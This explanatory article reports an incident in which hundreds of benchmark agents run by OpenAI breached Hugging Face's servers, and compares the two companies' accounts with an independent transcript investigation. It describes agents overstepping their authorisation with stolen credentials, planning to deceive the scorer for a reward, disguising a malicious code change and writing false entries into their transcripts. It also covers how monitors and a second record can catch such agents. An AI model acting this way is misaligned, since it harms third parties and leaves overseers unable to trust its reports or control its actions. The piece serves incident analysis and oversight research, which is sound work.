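OpenAI had the agents' transcripts throughout the attack but did not realise its agents were responsible until a week after it ended. There had been earlier signs. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on June 27 led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 5, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7.

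When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, OpenAI contacted it the next day as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Another alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, and on July 20 the two companies compared evidence. They found three matches:

- OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because the attacker had taken them.
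- The same outside account appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- So did the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

Any one of these could have had an innocent explanation, but together they were strong evidence. OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on July 21.

OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, but it suggests that the transcripts contained enough to raise the alarm if a person or an automated monitor had been reading them.

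### What the transcripts added

OpenAI invited in METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full reasoning, and a copy of the main message board.

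The board alone contained more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators traced messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, and so established that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of these had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The transcripts also suggested a different motive. Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. To pass a task, an agent must submit a secret string called a flag. The agents had worked out how to generate correct flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating. Many attacked Hugging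 Face to find out how the scorer worked, hoping to deceive it.

As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Nobody could have worked this out from Hugging Face's logs, because the downloads would look the same whether an agent wanted the answers or information about the scorer.

The investigators had a model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

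| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30. Hugging Face's inference was therefore partly right, and OpenAI's report also emphasises the search for solutions. The finding about the scorer has more detailed evidence, but the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. They also say the two motives were often hard to separate. Many agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful.

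The reasoning also bears on whether the attack was a mistake, because several agents acknowledged that it was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." More than 90% of the agents active on the board at that stage joined anyway. One refused because it considered the activity malicious. Another found that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's servers and decided not to on ethical grounds, but it kept using stolen credentials. Its reasoning supports Carreira's impression of caution, at least for that agent.

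### Limits of the inside investigation

The first limit was the choice of transcripts. OpenAI initially supplied about 285, which it found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that helped organise the attack without carrying out its obvious steps. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen because they mentioned the message board, including some from the first set. The investigators substantially revised their report as a result.

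The investigators then tested the coverage of the larger set by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts lacked some of the agent's actions, partly because resets of the test machines had erased recent history. Allowing for these gaps, they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the activity. They could estimate this only because the board was a second record of the same events.

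The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, giving only approximate start and end times for each run. The investigators had to reconstruct the action times, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. They took no payment, but estimate that they used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. Like Hugging Face, they found that safety filters interfered with the analysis, but OpenAI could give them a version of the model without those filters. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators took some time to notice. For example, it missed a large amount of data in an early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

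It also tended to take the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as something harmless. The model's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues therefore warn that their examples may be too charitable to the agents. They did not catch the model lying but could not rule it out, and agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack.

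OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13, and had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. It removed some quantities, some details of how it had trained and used the research model, and details of the machine resets. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions, but readers cannot check this.

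The investigators also say that they did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their conclusions.

### Why a transcript needs a second record

Wijk and colleagues found false records of commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts (at least 96). All the cases they found were small tests and easy to recognise. They acknowledge that they could have missed subtler ones, and their software overlooked some false records they knew about.

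OpenAI, however, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements could both be true if those logs differ from the transcripts the investigators received, but neither report explains the discrepancy. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that an agent's transcript can be wrong about which command ran.

A second record that the agent cannot alter can expose a false transcript entry, just as it can expose a log that the harness has falsified. For example, a transcript might show an agent printing a line of text at 16:07, while Hugging Face's logs show that a request from that agent started a program on one of the company's servers. The missing times in these transcripts would make the two records harder to match.

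The message board was a useful second record, but the agents could write to it. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages and saw none succeed. However, agents had administrator access to Artifactory before OpenAI copied the board on July 20, so they could have changed messages without being detected.

### The two accounts compared

| Question | Answer from outside | Answer from inside | Confidence |
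|---|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | Recovered actions run from July 9 to 13 | Agents entered Hugging Face's servers on July 11 and lost access on July 13 | High |
| What did the agents do there? | Ran code, took credentials and reached internal systems | The same, with code run on 41 production workers and four private code repositories downloaded | High |
| Whose agents were they? | Unknown on July 16 | OpenAI's, running on two models | High |
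| How many took part? | Unclear | About 700 | Moderate |
| Why did they attack? | To steal the benchmark's solutions | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked, though many also wanted solutions | Moderate |
| Did they know it was outside their task? | The logs could not settle this | Many said so in their reasoning | High for those agents, uncertain for the rest |
| Is the record complete? | No, Hugging Face recovered only some logs | No, most transcripts have gaps and some have false entries | High |

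The sources that agree in the first two rows are not fully independent. OpenAI wrote its report after Hugging Face had published its timeline, and Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from both companies. The matching credentials are stronger evidence, because each company had found them before the two shared their findings.

Some details still conflict. Wijk and colleagues report that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on July 10, while OpenAI reports fourteen at 09:41. The start of the intrusion is also uncertain. The first action Hugging Face recovered came six hours before OpenAI's first record of agents running code on the Modal customer's sandbox. Hugging Face also recovered ordinary submissions to the sandbox's evaluation program, and the early actions may have been some of these, but confirming this would require both companies'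 original logs.
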